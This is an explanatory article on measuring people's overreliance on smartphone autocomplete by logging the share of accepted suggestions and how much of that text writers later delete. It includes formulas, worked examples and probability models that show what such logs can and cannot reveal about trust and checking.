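# Measuring overreliance on AI suggestions by acceptance and later deletion: the case of smartphone autocomplete

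## Phone suggestions, trust and overreliance

Smartphone autocomplete is a keyboard feature that predicts what a person is about to write and suggests it as text. The writer taps to accept the suggestion or keeps typing. Because every tap passes through the keyboard, software can record how much of a message came from accepted suggestions and how much of that text the writer later deleted. Researchers who study writing with artificial intelligence use such figures to measure how much people rely on AI suggestions. A bolder interpretation is that the same figures also measure trust and whether writers check the text before sending it.

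### How a keyboard supplies text

Suppose a woman wants to text a friend, "Running late, see you at the station at six." She types "Runn", and "Running" appears in the strip above the keys. She taps it, and the strip then shows "late" before she has typed any of it. She taps that too. In its help pages for the Gboard keyboard, Google tells users to tap a word they want and drag one they dislike to the trash. According to Apple's *How to use Auto-Correction and predictive text on your iPhone*, the iPhone's predictions draw on the owner's past conversations, writing style and visits to websites.

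The phone can also suggest a whole phrase inside the message. After "see you at", the words "the station" may appear in grey just ahead of the cursor. On Android phones with Smart Compose, which Google (2021) presented as a way to reduce repetition and typos, a swipe accepts the phrase. On the iPhone, the space bar accepts it one word at a time, according to the Apple-focused site TapSmart.

Near the end, the writer's thumb lands on "u" instead of "i", and "six" comes out as "sux". When she presses the space bar, the keyboard automatically changes the word to "six", a feature called autocorrect. Apple leaves it on by default, and since iOS 17 the iPhone briefly underlines the words it has changed so that the writer can tap one and pick something else. On Gboard, pressing Backspace undoes the change. Gboard also has a proofreading tool that shows a "Fix it" button in the strip when it finds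 an error, and it changes the text only if the writer taps the button.

A suggestion is text that a system offers and the writer must accept before it enters the document. Completions, next words, grey phrases and "Fix it" corrections are all suggestions. Autocorrect is not, because it changes the text first and the writer has to act to undo the change. This matters when counting taps, because the writer may never have noticed an autocorrected word that stays in a message, whereas a suggestion needs at least one action from her. Even that action is not always deliberate, since the space bar that accepts a grey word on the iPhone also ends every word she types herself. Google's *Use writing tools with Gboard* describes newer commands that lengthen or shorten a passage the writer has already typed. After such a rewrite, it is much harder to tell which characters she typed and which the system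 produced.

All of these features need some way to rank the candidates, and current keyboards use a language model for it: a program that gives each possible next word a probability, based on the words before it. The keyboard combines that probability with the evidence of the taps. In a simple form, the score of a word *w* is

score(*w*) = P(*w* | earlier words) × P(taps | *w*)

where the last term is the chance that someone aiming for *w* would have hit those keys. Say that after "see you at the" the model gives "station" a probability of 4%, "stadium" 0.8% and "start" 0.2%. Other words may well rank above all of them at this point. Once the writer has typed "sta", the keyboard can discard every word that does not fit, and if only these candidates remain, their shares become 80%, 16% and 4%. "Station" takes the best place in the strip. Autocorrect can use the same calculation. The "u" key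 sits beside the "i" key, so "sux" is a likely slip for "six", and "six" is a far more probable word after "station at". FUTO's *Text Prediction*, the documentation of a smaller Android keyboard, describes one model that serves both next-word prediction and autocorrect, with a setting for how much weight the model gets.

The score reflects what people tend to write at that point in a message. It isn't based on when the writer will arrive, so the phone can suggest "seven" as easily as "six", and either will look equally plausible.

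### Trust, reliance and checking

Psychologists and engineers studied trust in machines long before phones could complete sentences, mostly with autopilots and industrial plants in mind. In *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review in the journal *Human Factors*, Lee and See found that some researchers defined trust as an expectation, some as a willingness to act, and some as the resulting state of being at risk. Lee and See defined it as the attitude that an agent, which may be a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they are vulnerable. Reliance is a behaviour, the observable act of using what the system offers.

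Lee and See place trust and reliance in a sequence taken from social psychology, in which beliefs shape an attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention becomes behaviour if circumstances allow. For example, a woman typing a message on the bus believes that the keyboard usually gets common words right, so she trusts it, intends to use its suggestion and taps "station". The log records only the tap, so anyone reading it has to infer the earlier steps. Trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", as Lee and See put it, and the tap also depends on her workload, the risk she perceives, the effort of using the feature and her confidence in her own ability.

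A person can rely on a system without trusting it. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of experiments in which people take advice from AI, Raees and Papangelis (2026) point out that someone may think little of a system and still have to use it. For example, a passenger holding a rail with one hand might find her keyboard's predictions poor but still read each one and tap it, because typing with one thumb is even slower.

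Trust without reliance is just as easy to find. A fast typist may believe that the suggestion strip is nearly always right but never look at it, because typing a word like "at" is quicker than glancing up. Lee and See likewise describe machine operators who trust the automation but don't use it, because they have no time to switch it on or find that doing so takes more effort than it saves.

Overreliance is accepting output that is wrong or unsuitable and that the person should have rejected. Underreliance is rejecting or ignoring output that would have helped. Raees and Papangelis distinguish the two by whether the accepted or rejected advice was correct. This works for a quiz question, but in a private message the standard has to be what the writer means. If a writer will be at the station at six but taps the suggestion "seven" in "See you at the station at seven", she has overrelied, even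 though the message has no spelling or grammar errors. This can happen without her intending to let the phone decide. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) describes overreliance as typically unintentional.

No level of use is excessive in itself. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026), a study of decision support in industrial tasks, gives several tests that researchers use for overreliance. The simplest compares how often people accept suggestions with how often the system is right. If 60 suggestions in 100 are right and a person accepts 80, at least 20 of the accepted ones were wrong. Another test checks whether people accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones. The most demanding compares how often people accept wrong suggestions when they would have been right alone with how often they accept right suggestions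 when they would have been wrong alone. All these tests require a record of which suggestions were right, and the last also requires knowing what the person would have done without help.

Checking a suggestion means looking at it and judging it. The writer can do this before tapping, by glancing at the strip, or afterwards, when she rereads the message. *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants* (2026) cites evidence that people rely more on an AI when checking its output takes a lot of effort. On a phone, the effort varies a good deal. A single word needs a glance and a grey phrase needs a moment's reading, but to check a train time the writer may have to leave the message and open another app.

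Lee and See note that people may monitor a highly trusted system less often, miss its occasional errors, and so come to trust it even more. In experiments they review, people whose only job was to watch the automation detected almost all of its failures, but people who also had other tasks were worse at detecting failures when the system was highly reliable. Someone who types while changing buses is probably closer to the busy group. However, Lee and See also consider the possibility that people monitor a machine about as often as its failure rate justifies, given the effort monitoring takes. A writer who sends "Running late" without rereading it may have judged the risk well.

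### The proposal

The proposed measure infers trust and checking from two numbers in a keyboard log. A high acceptance share would show that the writer trusts the keyboard, and a low later deletion rate would show that she doesn't check the text she accepts. The two together would be a warning sign of overreliance.

The acceptance share is the fraction of all the characters a person enters that come from accepted suggestions. The later deletion rate is the fraction of this accepted text that she later deletes, within a stated time or before sending, and retention is the fraction that remains. If 30 out of 100 characters come from suggestions and she later deletes 3 of those 30, her acceptance share is 30%, her later deletion rate is 10% and her retention is 90%. Under the proposal, the 37.3% acceptance share that researchers found in 2016 would be a finding about trust.

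Research on AI-assisted writing already uses measures of this kind, usually under the name "AI reliance". In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) divided the number of AI-suggested characters in a finished essay by its total number of characters. When a participant had edited a suggestion, they matched it against the final text and counted only the part that remained. This combines acceptance and deletion in a single figure, so a participant who accepts a lot of suggested text and then deletes most of it gets a low score. *AI Personalization Paradox* (2026) instead uses separate ratios for the accepted words that participants revised and the AI's words that remained unchanged in the submitted text.

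Some evidence suggests that such a measure responds to what people think of a system. In *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks*, Gao, Meltzoff and colleagues (2026) had 149 people in India and the United States write short texts with AI suggestions. Some participants first saw a chart of values that the researchers attributed to the AI. Seeing the chart lowered AI reliance by 20% on average, but only when it did not show the participant's own values beside the AI's. The suggestions were mostly neutral towards the values on the chart, so a changed view of the system seems to have been enough to make people rely on it less. This gives some support to the proposal's claim about trust, but not to its use for measuring overreliance, because the experiment did not establish which suggestions participants should have rejected.

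Calling the result trust is a stronger claim than calling it reliance. GitHub has made the stronger claim about programmers who accept suggestions from Copilot, its coding assistant. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) lists the acceptance rate (suggestions accepted divided by suggestions shown) among the common ways to gauge trust, alongside surveys and interviews. The researchers chose not to use it, partly because acceptance is a behaviour and trust is an attitude.

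That objection is correct, but it does not rule out the proposal, since behaviour can be good evidence of an attitude. Lee and See report that in experiments with a simulated industrial process, a time-series model of trust accounted for 60% to 86% of the variance in operators' reliance on automation. But those operators faced a real choice between manual and automatic control, and the researchers could compare the operators' behaviour with ratings of trust, whereas a phone log records only taps.

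Most taps on autocomplete suggestions probably don't involve trust. Lee and See's definition of trust requires uncertainty and something to lose. Someone who wants to type "late" and sees it in the suggestion strip may tap it just to save typing. Trust matters more when they accept a spelling they are unsure of or a phrase they haven't read to the end. The share of suggestions accepted doesn't distinguish between these cases.

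### Why take the measure from a log

The appeal of a log is clearest when it is compared with alternatives such as questionnaires, which ask people about their trust directly. *Engineering Students' Usage and Perceptions of GitHub Copilot in Open-Source Projects* (2026) used an established scale on which students rated, from 1 to 7, their agreement with statements such as "Copilot performs reliably". Such answers describe a tool in general, after people have used it. A person could rate her keyboard six out of seven and still read every suggested word, or rate it two and send her messages without reading them. Raees and Papangelis conclude that measurements of trust do not show whether people rely on a system appropriately.

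Laboratory tasks get closer to measuring overreliance because the experimenter can know the right answer. Raees and Papangelis found 22 studies that measured appropriate reliance by what people did, and 20 of them used a multi-step procedure. Typically, a participant answers alone, sees the AI's advice and may then change the answer, so the experimenter can see whether the advice helped or harmed. This procedure doesn't fit typing a message, because the suggestion is often on the screen before the writer has settled on a word, and there is no first answer to compare. Ibrahim and colleagues make a related criticism of methods that treat advice as a single item to accept or reject. For open-ended tasks such as writing, they think the number of words or suggestions a person adopts may be a more suitable measure of reliance. They would also track whether people verify what they adopt, and run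 controlled studies in which the experimenter deliberately inserts wrong suggestions so that the right response is known in advance.

Once the recording software is in place, counting adopted text from a log takes very little effort. Logging does not interrupt writers with questions, and it covers messages they send for their own reasons. It can also run for months, which is useful because trust changes with experience. Lee and See describe trust as falling gradually after a fault and recovering just as gradually. One questionnaire would measure trust at only one moment in that process. A log could show whether a writer accepts fewer suggestions after an embarrassing mistake, and how many days pass before she returns to her old habits.

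## How to compute acceptance and later deletion from a keyboard log

To calculate the acceptance share and the later deletion rate, the keyboard has to record where each character came from when it enters the message, then track it until the writer deletes it or sends the message. The finished message is not enough because typed and accepted words look the same in it.

### Tagging each character

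The procedure has four steps:

1. When a character enters the message, tag it with its origin: typed, accepted, autocorrected or pasted. An accepted character also gets the number of its suggestion and the time of acceptance.
2. When the writer edits the message, keep the tags on all the characters outside the edited part, even if they move. Give new characters new tags.
3. When a tagged character disappears, record the time and the cause, such as the Delete key or an autocorrect.
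4. When the writer sends the message, record the time and stop.

Suppose the writer types "Runn" and taps "Running", which adds "ing" from suggestion 1. She types a space and taps "late", which is suggestion 2. If she goes back and inserts "a bit " before "late", the letters of "late" move six places to the right and stay tagged as suggestion 2. If she then replaces "late" with "behind", the log records four deleted characters from suggestion 2 and six typed characters.

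Each character needs its own tag because, as *Beyond the Chat* (2023) points out, a writer may later remove part of an accepted suggestion or add words in the middle of it. InkSync, the AI text editor presented in that paper, marks every character as the user's or the system's and links each system character to the edit that introduced it. It saves the document at intervals and tracks those characters by aligning the new version with the old one, using the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. The alignment can go wrong when the same letters occur twice. If a message contains "the the", with one word typed and the other accepted, the result looks the same whichever one the writer deletes.

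A log that tracks every edit as it happens doesn't have this problem. Microsoft's *Moves ARC telemetry tracking to core*, a change to the source code of the programming editor Visual Studio Code, labels each edit with its source and updates the record of surviving characters after every later edit. The sources are AI, the user, the editor (when it reformats code, for example), external programs and "unknown". A phone log needs an "unknown" label too, because dictation or another app may put text into the message.

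Researchers without access to the keyboard software have to infer some of what it does. In *The Effects of Predictive Features of Mobile Keyboards on Text Entry Speed*, Alharbi, Stuerzlinger and Putze (2020) ran a typing experiment on a web page that compared the text field before and after each change. They asked participants to turn off their phones' own predictions, and detected those who hadn't from the timing of the latest characters, the length of the new text and how much it differed from the old. The web page had its own suggestion strip, so the researchers could log every suggestion shown and every one picked.

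The four origin tags are usually enough for single words on a phone, but they are least useful for commands that rewrite a whole passage. *Who Asked for This?* (2026) argues that a label of "human" or "AI" cannot explain how proofreading, revising and rewriting shaped the same passage in turn. It proposes recording each request with the writer's intent, the place in the text, and the wording before and after.

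The log doesn't have to store the words. In *Spatial model personalization in Gboard*, Sivek and Riley (2022) used the type and timing of events to measure how often people changed words on Google's keyboard, without storing the text. A phone could likewise do the tagging itself and send researchers only the counts.

### Formulas and a worked example

Let *N* be all the characters entered, *A* the characters entered by accepting suggestions, and *D* the accepted characters that the writer deletes before sending. Then:

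acceptance share = *A* / *N*

later deletion rate = *D* / *A*

retention = 1 − *D* / *A*

acceptance rate = suggestions accepted / suggestions shown

Suppose a writer enters 120 characters, of which 48 come from eight accepted suggestions. She deletes all of one accepted six-letter word, two letters of another accepted word, and nothing else. The final message has 112 characters, of which 40 come from suggestions.

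| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptance share | 48 / 120 | 40% |
| Accepted share of the final text | 40 / 112 | 35.7% |
| Later deletion rate, by character | 8 / 48 | 16.7% |
| Later deletion rate, suggestions deleted whole | 1 / 8 | 12.5% |
| Later deletion rate, suggestions with any letter deleted | 2 / 8 | 25% |

The 40% describes how the writer entered her text, and the 35.7% describes what her friend receives. Studies of AI-assisted writing often use the final text. For example, *Who Owns the Text?* (2026) logs each acceptance and the text it inserted to estimate how much of the final draft came from AI. Agarwal and colleagues did much the same with their essays.

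Corrected typing errors lower the acceptance share but not the final-text share. If the same writer also mistypes 30 letters and deletes them, she has entered 150 characters and her acceptance share falls to 32%. Her final-text share stays at 35.7% because the deleted letters are not in the final text. The final text is therefore the better denominator for comparing a careful typist with a clumsy one. The denominator for the later deletion rate should always be the accepted text alone, because the rate measures how much of that text was later deleted.

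The three deletion rates come from the same two edits, yet the highest is twice the lowest. The rate by character gives long suggestions more weight. The rate that counts only suggestions deleted whole treats a trimmed word as fully kept, and the rate that counts any deletion treats removing a final "s" the same as removing a whole phrase. Reporting the rate by character along with the number of suggestions deleted whole loses the least information.

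A simpler statistic, which needs no tags, is the number of backspace presses divided by the number of characters in the final text. *Simulating Word Suggestion Usage in Mobile Typing* (2026) uses it because the older measure, backspaces per sentence, depended on sentence length. If the writer in the example presses Backspace once for each deleted letter, the result is 8 / 112, or 7.1%. This statistic can't replace the later deletion rate, because it would be the same if she had deleted eight letters she typed herself.

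Acceptance across several messages can mean the share of all their characters pooled together or the average of each message's share. If the writer also sends "On my way!", ten characters that she accepted as a single phrase, pooling gives 58 / 130, or 44.6%, and averaging gives 70%. Pooling is better for describing a person's typing as a whole, because a few one-tap replies can dominate the average.

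### How many suggestions did the writer see?

The acceptance rate depends on whether the suggestions shown are counted as displays or as individual words. A phone usually displays three words at a time and updates them after every keystroke. Suppose the strip changes 80 times while the woman writes her message, and she accepts eight suggestions. Her acceptance rate is 10% of the 80 displays, but 3.3% of the 240 words displayed. The rate per word can never exceed 33.3%, because she can accept at most one word from each display.

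Both figures also depend on when she taps. If the right word appears after two letters and she takes it after four, the log contains two displays that she apparently rejected, although she may not have looked up. The acceptance share avoids this problem because it uses only text that entered the message. But it doesn't measure how many suggestions she passed over, so a log should record both the suggestions shown and the text entered.

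### Keystroke savings

Keystroke savings are a measure of effort. The formula in Trnka and McCoy (2008), in *Evaluating Word Prediction*, compares the number of keys needed to type a text letter by letter, *K*₀, with the number pressed when predictions are available, *K*:

keystroke savings = (*K*₀ − *K*) / *K*₀

In the example, typing the final message letter by letter would take 112 keystrokes. The writer typed 72 characters, tapped eight suggestions and pressed Backspace eight times, a total of 88. She therefore saved 24 / 112, or 21.4%, of the keystrokes, well below her acceptance share of 40%.

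Trnka and McCoy stress that the formula needs a definition of a keystroke. They studied devices that speak for people with speech and motor impairments, where the user presses a "speak" key after each utterance. Counting that key lowered the savings by 0.8–1.0%. For a phrase-copying experiment in *Typing Efficiency and Suggestion Accuracy Influence the Benefits and Adoption*, Roy, Berlioux and colleagues (2021) ignored the tap that accepts a suggestion, left out editing, and counted the space that the keyboard adds after the word as part of the suggestion. Without taps and editing, the savings in the example rise to 40 / 112, or 35.7%, the same as the final-text share.

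Accepting a suggestion and deleting part of it can take fewer keystrokes than typing the whole word. Roy and colleagues describe a person who wants "select" and sees "selected". Accepting it saves her six letters, and she then deletes "e", "d" and the automatic space, for a net saving of three keystrokes, not counting the tap. Trnka and McCoy likewise note that accepting a word with the wrong ending and correcting it can be the quickest way to enter the intended word. A log would record that the person who wanted "select" deleted three of the nine characters she accepted, a rate of 33.3%, though she may have planned to do so before tapping.

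### Which text counts as accepted

The 48 characters in the example are those the taps added. Suppose the writer had already typed the first three letters of four of the accepted words. Crediting those words in full would move 12 letters from typed to accepted and raise the acceptance share from 40% to 50%. If the taps added all eight of the deleted letters, the later deletion rate falls from 16.7% to 13.3%. Microsoft's code uses the narrower count. It removes any beginning or ending that the old and new text share before it credits the edit, so a tap that turns "recieve" into "receive" counts as two accepted characters. This rule is better for measuring how much text the system supplied, but it gives little weight to a correction that may have mattered a lot to the writer.

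The same question applies to automatic spaces, though they involve fewer characters. If the keyboard added eight of the other 72 characters as spaces after accepted words, crediting them to the suggestions gives 56 / 120, or 46.7%. Either rule is defensible, but the analyst has to apply the same rule to deletions, because deleting a word often leaves its space behind.

Autocorrections should be tagged separately from accepted suggestions. *ResearchIME* (Buschek, Bisinger and Alt, 2018), a field study with a purpose-built phone keyboard, recorded 7,686 autocorrections. The corrected words averaged 5.24 characters, of which autocorrect changed only about 1.27. Counting whole words would therefore credit autocorrect with about four times as many characters as counting only the changes. Counting autocorrections as acceptances would also make writers who hit more wrong keys appear to trust their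 keyboards more.

The two are sometimes hard to tell apart. In the strip that Alharbi and colleagues built to resemble Android's, pressing the space bar selects the middle suggestion, which is as ambiguous in a log as accepting the iPhone's grey words with the same key. The analyst could tag words entered this way separately and calculate the acceptance share with and without them.

Pasted text can change the result even more. If the writer pastes an 80-character address into her message, the acceptance share falls from 40% to 24%, although she used the suggestions in the same way. Pastes are best left out of the denominator and reported separately. Experimenters can avoid the problem by restricting pasting. Alharbi and colleagues disabled copying and pasting, and one study in *Beyond the Chat* blocked pastes of more than 50 characters to discourage people from bringing in text from a search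 engine or another AI system. On an ordinary phone, a paste may well contain a chatbot's answer, which the keyboard can't distinguish from an address. When the writer cuts an accepted phrase and pastes it elsewhere in the same message, the phrase should keep its old tags. Otherwise the log will show the move as a deletion.

### Deleting a word and entering it again

People also delete accepted words they want to keep. A writer who notices a mistake near the start of a sentence may hold down Backspace until she reaches it, then retype the rest. In Roy and colleagues' experiment, participants couldn't move the cursor, so to fix an earlier letter they had to delete every character after it, including any correct words they had accepted.

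Suppose the six-letter word in the example disappears this way and the writer enters it again, bringing her total to 126 characters entered. Her acceptance share is 38.1% if she types the word by hand. If she accepts it from the strip instead, the accepted characters rise to 54 and the share to 42.9%, even though the finished message is the same.

If she retypes the word by hand, her later deletion rate is still 16.7% when the log counts every deletion. It falls to 4.2% when the log treats the word as restored, because then only the two trimmed letters are missing. The first figure is right for a study of editing effort, but the second is closer to what the proposed measure needs, since she evidently wanted the word. The keyboard can detect a restored word by checking on the phone whether the same word returns to the same place before she sends the message. A log that only compares saved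 versions may miss the deletion if she deletes and retypes the word between two saves.

### Retention over time

A later deletion rate means little without a time limit. If the writer removes the two letters three seconds after accepting their word, and deletes the six-letter word 90 seconds after accepting it, the rate is 4.2% with a 30-second window and 16.7% with a two-minute window. A curve shows both. For every time *t* after acceptance, it gives

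*R*(*t*) = accepted characters still present at time *t* / all accepted characters

The clock starts separately for each suggestion. In the example, the curve starts at 100%, drops to 95.8% at three seconds and to 83.3% at 90 seconds. A single rate would not show this difference in timing. An early drop may come from mistaken taps and trimmed endings, and a later one from rereading, though these are only plausible explanations.

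Microsoft measures points on such a curve for accepted code. It reports how many characters remain unmodified after 30 seconds and after 2, 5, 10 and 15 minutes, and calls this measure "accepted and retained characters". GitHub's *The road to better completions* gives this figure alongside the acceptance rate. Most of these measurements come too late for a text message, which the writer may send within half a minute.

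The result also depends on when the window starts. Sivek and Riley use the Words Modified Ratio, the proportion of all words, typed or accepted, that people change after first committing them to the text. They note that it leaves out errors people overlook and includes changes made only because someone prefers another word. *Neural Search Space in Gboard Decoder* (2024) uses the same name for a ratio that also includes words people change while still typing them. For the same typing, the second ratio is always equal to or higher than the first, so the two sets of results are not directly comparable.

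When the writer presses Send, the app clears the text field. Comparing the field before and after would count everything in it as deleted, giving a later deletion rate of 100%. Researchers therefore need to treat sending as the end of observation. They also need a rule for abandoned drafts, which have no sending time. If the app allows people to edit sent messages, researchers should either include those edits in the log or report that observation stops at the first send.

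Sending also shortens the observation of some suggestions more than others. A word that the writer accepts five seconds before sending can't contribute any evidence about deletion after 30 seconds. Statisticians call this censoring, and the usual way to handle it is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which at each deletion time counts only the characters still under observation:

*S*(*t*) = product of (1 − *dᵢ* / *nᵢ*) over all deletion times up to *t*

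Here *dᵢ* is the number of characters deleted at that time after acceptance, and *nᵢ* is the number still present and observable just before. Suppose all 48 accepted characters are observable at three seconds, when the writer deletes two. By 90 seconds, another 22 have been sent and can no longer be observed, leaving 24, and she deletes six of those. The estimate is (1 − 2/48) × (1 − 6/24), or 71.9%, compared with 83.3% on the simple curve. Characters from the same suggestion tend to be deleted together, so the margin of error should be calculated from the variation between writers or messages, not by treating each character as a separate observation.

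The 71.9% figure is an estimate of how much accepted text would survive for 90 seconds if the message stayed open that long. It assumes that text already sent would have been as likely to be deleted, if left unsent, as the text still on the screen. That is doubtful, because people tend to send a message when they are satisfied with it. The deletion rate up to sending, 16.7%, doesn't depend on this assumption and is the better headline figure for messages. It should be reported with the time between acceptance and sending, because a phrase accepted one second before sending has almost no chance of being deleted.

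## What acceptance and deletion can show in theory

Even a log that tags every character correctly records only what the writer did with a suggestion. If she taps "station", the log entry is the same whether she checked that it was the word she wanted or tapped without looking. A small probability model shows how much this affects acceptance and later deletion as measures of overreliance.

### Three writers

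Suppose a fraction *q* of the suggestions are wrong, meaning they differ from what the writer wants to say. She checks a suggestion before accepting it with probability *a*, and checks an accepted one afterwards with probability *b*. For simplicity, assume that a check always catches an error, that she accepts every suggestion unless she has caught an error in it, and that she deletes accepted text only if it is wrong. Assume also that all suggestions are equally long, so counting suggestions gives the same rates as counting characters.

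She catches and rejects a fraction *qa* of the suggestions and accepts the rest. The accepted ones include a fraction *q*(1 − *a*) that are wrong, and she later finds and deletes a share *b* of those. Dividing by the amount she accepted gives:

acceptance rate = 1 − *qa*

later deletion rate = *bq*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *qa*)

leftover error = (1 − *b*)*q*(1 − *a*) / (1 − *qa*)

Leftover error is the share of accepted text that is wrong and stays in the message. A study of overreliance needs this number most, and a keyboard log doesn't contain it. Here are three writers who each receive 1,000 suggestions:

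| | Kate | Leo | Ruth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestions that are wrong (*q*) | 20% | 0.6% | 20% |
| Chance of checking before accepting (*a*) | 0% | 0% | 95% |
| Chance of checking afterwards (*b*) | 3% | 100% | 50% |
| Suggestions accepted | 1,000 | 1,000 | 810 |
| Accepted, then deleted | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Wrong and left in the text | 194 | 0 | 5 |
| **Acceptance rate** | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| **Later deletion rate** | 0.6% | 0.6% | 0.6% |
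| **Leftover error** | 19.4% | 0% | 0.6% |

Kate has a poor keyboard and almost never rereads, while Leo has an excellent keyboard and rereads everything. Their logs are identical, so both would get the same overreliance warning under the proposed measure, although nearly a fifth of Kate's accepted text is wrong and Leo sends no errors. Ruth has the same poor keyboard as Kate but catches 195 of its 200 errors, nearly all before accepting the suggestions. Her later deletion rate is as low as Kate's because she accepts few errors that she would need to delete.

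The log provides two numbers, and the model has three unknowns. If *A* is the acceptance rate and *D* the later deletion rate, the formulas can be turned round:

*a* = (1 − *A*) / *q*

*b* = *AD* / (*q* − 1 + *A*)

Both answers depend on *q*. For the log that Kate and Leo share, *b* is 3% if a fifth of the suggestions are wrong, 30% if 2% are wrong, and 100% if 0.6% are wrong. The error rate must be at least 0.6%, since the writer deleted that much, but the log sets no useful upper limit. Ruth's log has the same problem. If half of her suggestions were wrong, the same two rates would mean that she caught only 38% of errors beforehand and under 2% of the rest afterwards, and that about 38% of her accepted text was wrong.

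One exception is that a writer who accepts every suggestion and later deletes some as wrong can't have been catching errors before she tapped. The log shows this about both Kate and Leo without any knowledge of *q*, but it still doesn't show whether they reread.

The error rate for a particular writer is hard to measure. A developer can test a keyboard on a large collection of messages, but someone who writes in dialect or mentions many unusual names will get wrong suggestions more often than the test indicates. Experiments that plant errors avoid this problem because the experimenter decides how many suggestions are wrong.

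### Where the simple model fails

The least realistic assumption is that the writer accepts every suggestion she hasn't recognized as wrong. People writing on phones ignore most suggestions, often without seeing them. Suppose Kate ignores 19% of her suggestions at random and otherwise behaves as before. Her acceptance rate falls to 81%, her later deletion rate stays at 0.6%, and her log now looks like Ruth's. Their keyboards have the same error rate, so knowing it no longer helps us tell the two writers apart.

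It would help to know which suggestions were wrong. Kate accepts 81% of the right ones and 81% of the wrong ones, whereas Ruth accepts all the right ones and 5% of the wrong ones. To make this comparison, someone has to mark each suggestion as right or wrong, because the keyboard's overall accuracy isn't enough.

People also probably check selectively, looking harder at a long word or an unfamiliar name than at "the". The *a* in the formulas is really the chance of checking a wrong suggestion, because checking a right one doesn't change the log. Ruth checks 950 of her 1,000 suggestions before accepting them. A writer with a good sense of where the keyboard goes wrong might check 95% of the wrong suggestions and only 5% of the right ones, and produce the same log as Ruth with 230 checks. Even in the best case, then, these measures show how many errors a writer catches but not how much she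 checks.

Checks also miss errors. If a check before acceptance catches an error only some of the time, *a* becomes the chance of checking multiplied by the chance of noticing, and the same goes for *b*. Someone who rereads every message but notices only 3% of the wrong words, perhaps because they are spelled correctly and fit the sentence, produces Kate's log exactly. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a mathematical study of workers who can hand tasks to an AI, describe noticing with a curve:

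chance of detecting an error = 1 − *e*^(−*αs*)

Here *s* is the effort a person spends on checking, from 0 to 1, and *α* is their skill at it. The curve flattens as effort rises because people find the obvious errors first. With *α* = 1, a person at full effort detects 63% of errors. With *α* = 2, they detect the same share at half the effort. Only the product of skill and effort affects the result, so we can't infer how hard someone tried from the number of errors they catch.

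Other deletions have nothing to do with errors. The writer who replaced "late" with "behind" had accepted the word she wanted and then preferred another. Suppose someone with Kate's keyboard never catches an error but changes her mind about 0.75% of the right suggestions she accepts. Right suggestions make up 80% of all those she accepts, so her later deletion rate is 0.6%, the same as Leo's, and 20% of her accepted text is wrong.

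Accidental taps can distort the rate even more. If 1% of Leo's acceptances are slips of the thumb that he deletes at once, his later deletion rate rises from 0.6% to about 1.6%. He would look more than twice as careful, even though most of his deletions would just be correcting slips. An analyst could exclude words deleted within a second or two of being accepted. That should remove many of the slips, but it would also remove wrong words that the writer spotted immediately.

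Comparisons over time are a little more reliable. If the same person uses the same keyboard for the same kind of messages, her habits of trimming words and changing her mind may stay roughly constant, in which case they wouldn't explain a sudden fall in deletions. But deletions could also fall because the keyboard has learned her vocabulary and now makes better suggestions.

### Tests for excessive reliance

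The three tests for overreliance in *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* each give a strange verdict on at least one plausible writer.

A fourth hypothetical writer, Tom, types short common words himself and accepts suggestions only for long or unusual ones, where his keyboard makes most of its mistakes. Of every 100 suggestions, 80 are right and 20 are wrong. He accepts 40 of the right ones and all 20 of the wrong ones, so a third of the suggestions he accepts are wrong.

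| Test: reliance is excessive if... | Kate | Leo | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the acceptance rate is above the system's accuracy | 100% against 80%: yes | 100% against 99.4%: yes | 81% against 80%: yes | 60% against 80%: no |
| the writer accepts wrong suggestions more often than right ones | 100% against 100%: no | 100% against 100%: no | 5% against 100%: no | 100% against 50%: yes |

Comparing acceptance with accuracy flags everyone except Tom, who accepts the highest proportion of wrong text. In the simple model, the acceptance rate exceeds accuracy by *q*(1 − *a*), the fraction of suggestions that are wrong but accepted. Anyone who accepts even one error therefore fails the test, including Ruth. But the test works only because the model's writers accept all the right suggestions. Tom ignores half of his, which lowers his acceptance rate enough to hide the 20 errors he accepts.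 Since phone users ignore so many suggestions, most of them would pass.

Comparing how often people accept wrong and right suggestions identifies Tom but not Kate, who accepts everything. A person who can't tell good suggestions from bad will accept both at about the same rate. The test therefore detects only people who accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones, a much smaller group than people who rely too much.

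The most demanding test makes the same comparison but also uses what the person would have done alone. In their review, Raees and Papangelis list the eight possible combinations of a person's first answer, the AI's advice and the final decision, each either correct or incorrect. This approach counts only the four in which either the person or the AI, but not both, was correct at the start. In the other four, both were right or both were wrong, so following the advice may have made no difference.

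Suppose Tom, typing alone, would have misspelled 10 of the 80 words that the keyboard got right, and he accepted all 10 of those suggestions. He could have correctly typed the 40 words for which he ignored right suggestions, so ignoring them only meant more typing. Of the 20 words that the keyboard got wrong, he would have typed 15 correctly, but he accepted the wrong suggestions for all 15. Tom passes the comparison because he accepted 100% of the right suggestions for words he would have misspelled and 100% of the wrong suggestions for words he would have typed correctly.

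He would still have done better without suggestions, making 15 errors (10 where the keyboard was right and five where it was wrong) instead of 20. The test doesn't show this because it compares rates, and suggestions could harm him in more cases than they could help him. Counting the 15 errors introduced and the 10 prevented would give a clearer answer than either percentage.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, object to the more basic assumption that accepting a wrong recommendation is always overreliance. They define reliance as the probability that someone follows the AI when its recommendation differs from their own choice. On a phone, this would exclude the many taps on words the writer was about to type anyway. Overreliance then means relying on the AI more than a rational decision-maker with the same information would.

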